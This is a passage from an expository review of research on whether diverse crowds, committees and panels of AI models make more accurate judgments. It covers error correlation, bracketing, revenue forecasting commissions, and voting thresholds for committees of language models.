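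De Oliveira and Nisbett give three conditions that a small mixed crowd must meet to do better than a homogeneous one. Social identity must predict people's judgments, its effect must be at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates must "bracket" the truth, with one above it and the other below. Their seven survey studies suggest that real judgments rarely meet all three.

Some algebra shows why the effect has to be fairly large. Suppose the average estimates of two social groups miss the truth by e₁ and e₂, and individual answers scatter around each group's average with standard deviation s. A crowd of n people from the first group has an expected squared error of e₁² + s²/n. A crowd drawn equally from both has

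((e₁ + e₂)/2)² + s²/n.

Mixing the two groups reduces the expected squared error by ((e₁ − e₂)/2)² compared with the average of the two uniform crowds, so halving the gap between e₁ and e₂ cuts the benefit to a quarter. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for crowds of eight, with s = 1.

| Gap between group averages | Uniform crowds, truth midway | Mixed crowd, truth midway | Uniform crowds, truth 0.5 from midpoint | Mixed crowd, truth 0.5 from midpoint |
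|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

When the gap is 0.2, mixing the groups makes little difference, even if the truth lies exactly between them. In the last two columns, both groups err in the same direction when the gap is 0.2 or 0.5. A crowd drawn only from the group nearer the truth then beats the mixed crowd, but the organiser would have to know which group that was.

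Opposite biases are the voting counterpart of bracketing, and demographic labels lose their value in the same way. Replacing one of three X-voters with a Y-voter, who has the opposite bias, raised majority accuracy from 0.594 to 0.666. If the organiser sees only a demographic label, and X-voters make up 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, the gain is much smaller. Three people from one group reach 0.646 on average, and two from one group with one from the other reach 0.649. Mixing the groups therefore gives only 4 percent of the gain from choosing by bias directly. With proportions of 80 and 20 percent, it would give 36 percent.

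People seem to expect much more of demographic diversity. In *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, a poster by the same two researchers, participants guessed how other social groups had answered questions about a primary election, a football game and a festival concert. They overestimated how much identity affected the answers. Depending on the subject, between 56 and 84 percent expected a diverse crowd to be the most accurate, and no more than 18 percent expected no difference. Even when the researchers averaged these imagined answers in place of real ones, diverse crowds did better only on the concert, where their error was about a quarter smaller.

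Few studies check whether demographic variety makes errors less correlated. In a student thesis with 162 participants, Baars compared uniform samples with samples that were mixed on one demographic characteristic at a time. The mixed samples did not show significantly lower correlations, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence that no difference exists.

Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues (2024), in *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser*, studied twins, who are far more alike than members of the same demographic group. In two studies with 602 participants in total, twins separately estimated the number of sweets in nine jars. Their average age was about 12 in one study and 17 in the other. The researchers then averaged the estimates of two people at a time. The averages from unrelated pairs were more accurate than those from identical twins, by 0.11 standard deviations in each study,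 but not significantly more accurate than those from non-identical twins, who had also grown up together.

The studies included only 36 and 33 pairs of identical twins, and the first result was barely significant (p = 0.049). Counting sweets also requires almost no background knowledge, so it is a poor test of whether people from different backgrounds contribute different information. But the results suggest that two people who share a home, parents and age can still make errors different enough for averaging to work about as well as it does for strangers.

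A mix of approaches to a question may help a crowd more than a mix of kinds of people. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* (2020) reports three experiments in which some people judged intuitively and others analytically. Crowds that combined the two approaches were more accurate than crowds that used only one. In the first two experiments, two judges' errors were less correlated when one judged intuitively and the other analytically than when both used the same approach. In the third, mixed crowds were more accurate than purely analytical ones, even though individual analytical judgments were more accurate than intuitive ones.

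These experiments link a group's composition to both its error correlations and its accuracy, which makes them better evidence for the proposed mechanism than a comparison of crowds' accuracy alone. But they do not measure accuracy separately in the two states, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from offsetting biases.

### When the effect depends on group size

The best-known field evidence on official committees comes from revenue forecasts in US states. In *Organizational Structure and the Optimal Design of Policymaking Panels*, Krause and Douglas (2013) studied commissions whose members agree on a forecast of their state's general fund revenue. According to Krause's summary for the American Journal of Political Science, 26 states use such commissions, which typically have three to nine members. Members differ in party, in how they were appointed and in whether they represent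 the governor, the legislature or another office. The data cover forecasts from 1987 to 2008.

Krause and Douglas found that making a small commission less diverse lowered its accuracy, but making a large one more diverse lowered accuracy by slightly more than three times as much. By their estimates, the commissions in Massachusetts and Florida were too small and uniform, and those in New York and Washington were too large and diverse. Their explanation is that people with different expertise and interests find it harder to combine what they know, and that this gets worse as more of them have to agree.

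The study measures only each commission's joint forecast, so it cannot show whether members' errors offset one another before they negotiated, or how accurate each member would have been alone. States also design their own commissions, and states with sharper partisan conflict or less predictable revenue may have chosen larger and more varied ones. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this.

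Krause and Douglas propose, among other remedies, that members rely only on information from the commission's independent staff. That should make agreement easier, but it also exposes all members to the same mistakes because they share one source.

In models without coordination costs, diversity can be more valuable in large groups. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* considers forecasters of different types, whose errors covary more within a type than between types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group. Averaging over a large group removes most of the individual error but not the shared error, so the type whose members' errors covary least should then be in the majority.

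Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan (2021), in *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, found a pattern closer to this in an experiment. They surveyed participants on 29 traits, including education, politics and performance on a reasoning test. They randomly assigned the more typical participants to work with people who were either similar to them or different. Participants in groups of about five or 25 forecast eight geopolitical events, first alone, then after searching online, and finally after discussion.

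Before participants searched for information, the distance between two people's traits did not predict how strongly their forecasts correlated (r = 0.12, p = 0.38). After the search, people whose traits differed more made less correlated forecasts (r = −0.39, p = 0.006). Participants knew little about the obscure questions at first, so their traits seem to have affected what they found more than what they already believed. This might explain why demographic variety could matter for a research task but not for a quick estimate.

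The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier error, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2. In their fitted model of final forecasts, diversity reduced the error of large groups from 0.16 to 0.09. When they combined the forecasts of several small groups, diversity raised the error from 0.07 to 0.10.

This evidence is fragile. The group-level benefit of diversity and its dependence on group size were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and there was only one large group of each composition. An earlier version, *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, lists the eight events. Seven did not happen, so only one question, about a Hungarian election, tested accuracy on events that happened. The researchers checked that a general preference for low probabilities did not explain their results, but one question cannot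 show how accurate each person is when an event does happen.

The two studies do not strictly contradict each other. A large commission in Krause and Douglas's data has about nine members, which is much closer in size to the experiment's small groups than to its large ones. The commissions also had to settle political differences, while the online groups only had to agree on a forecast.

### Committees of AI models

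The same language models can judge hundreds of questions with known answers, so researchers can measure both quantities directly. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) asked 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items, each known to be good or bad. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Each model judged every item four times, which gave 174,384 votes.

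Among models with downloadable weights, the average error correlation between models from different families was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Whether an item was good or bad therefore made little difference on average, although it could matter for particular pairs. These are latent correlations, between continuous scores assumed to lie behind the yes-or-no votes, and are higher than correlations between the votes themselves. If two models are each right with probability 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.58 corresponds to about 0.35 between their votes. The figures exclude models that approved or rejected nearly everything. Repeated answers from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, so a vote among three of them was hardly better than a single answer.

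Li and Hai used half of the items to choose how many approvals a committee should require, given the losses from accepting a bad item and from rejecting a good one. They then measured the losses on the other half.

| Rule | Average loss on new items |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold given measured correlations | 50.77 |

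Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41 percent of cases but accounted for only 18 percent of the total improvement. The rest came from adjusting the threshold to the models' accuracy in each state and to how serious each of the two errors is, an adjustment similar to the quota remedy for biased voters. The comparison is with thresholds chosen by assuming independent errors, so it does not isolate the effect of having different correlations in the two states. Isolating that effect would require a comparison with thresholds chosen by assuming equal correlations.

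Li and Hai analyze, in theory, equally accurate models that share a single source of error. If each model is right 80 percent of the time and the latent correlation is 0.58, their formula implies that even a committee of unlimited size errs 13 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one model. If errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a smaller majority, and the best rule may reject an item that every model approves.

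Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, use a model and simulations, not measured votes, to study what a user can learn from disagreement alone. With twenty independent advisers who are each right with probability 0.9, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61 percent of the time. When the simulated advisers are correlated, such splits become rarer and unanimous mistakes more common. If a panel splits less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, its members may be making the same errors, though easy questions and differences in accuracy can also make splits rarer.
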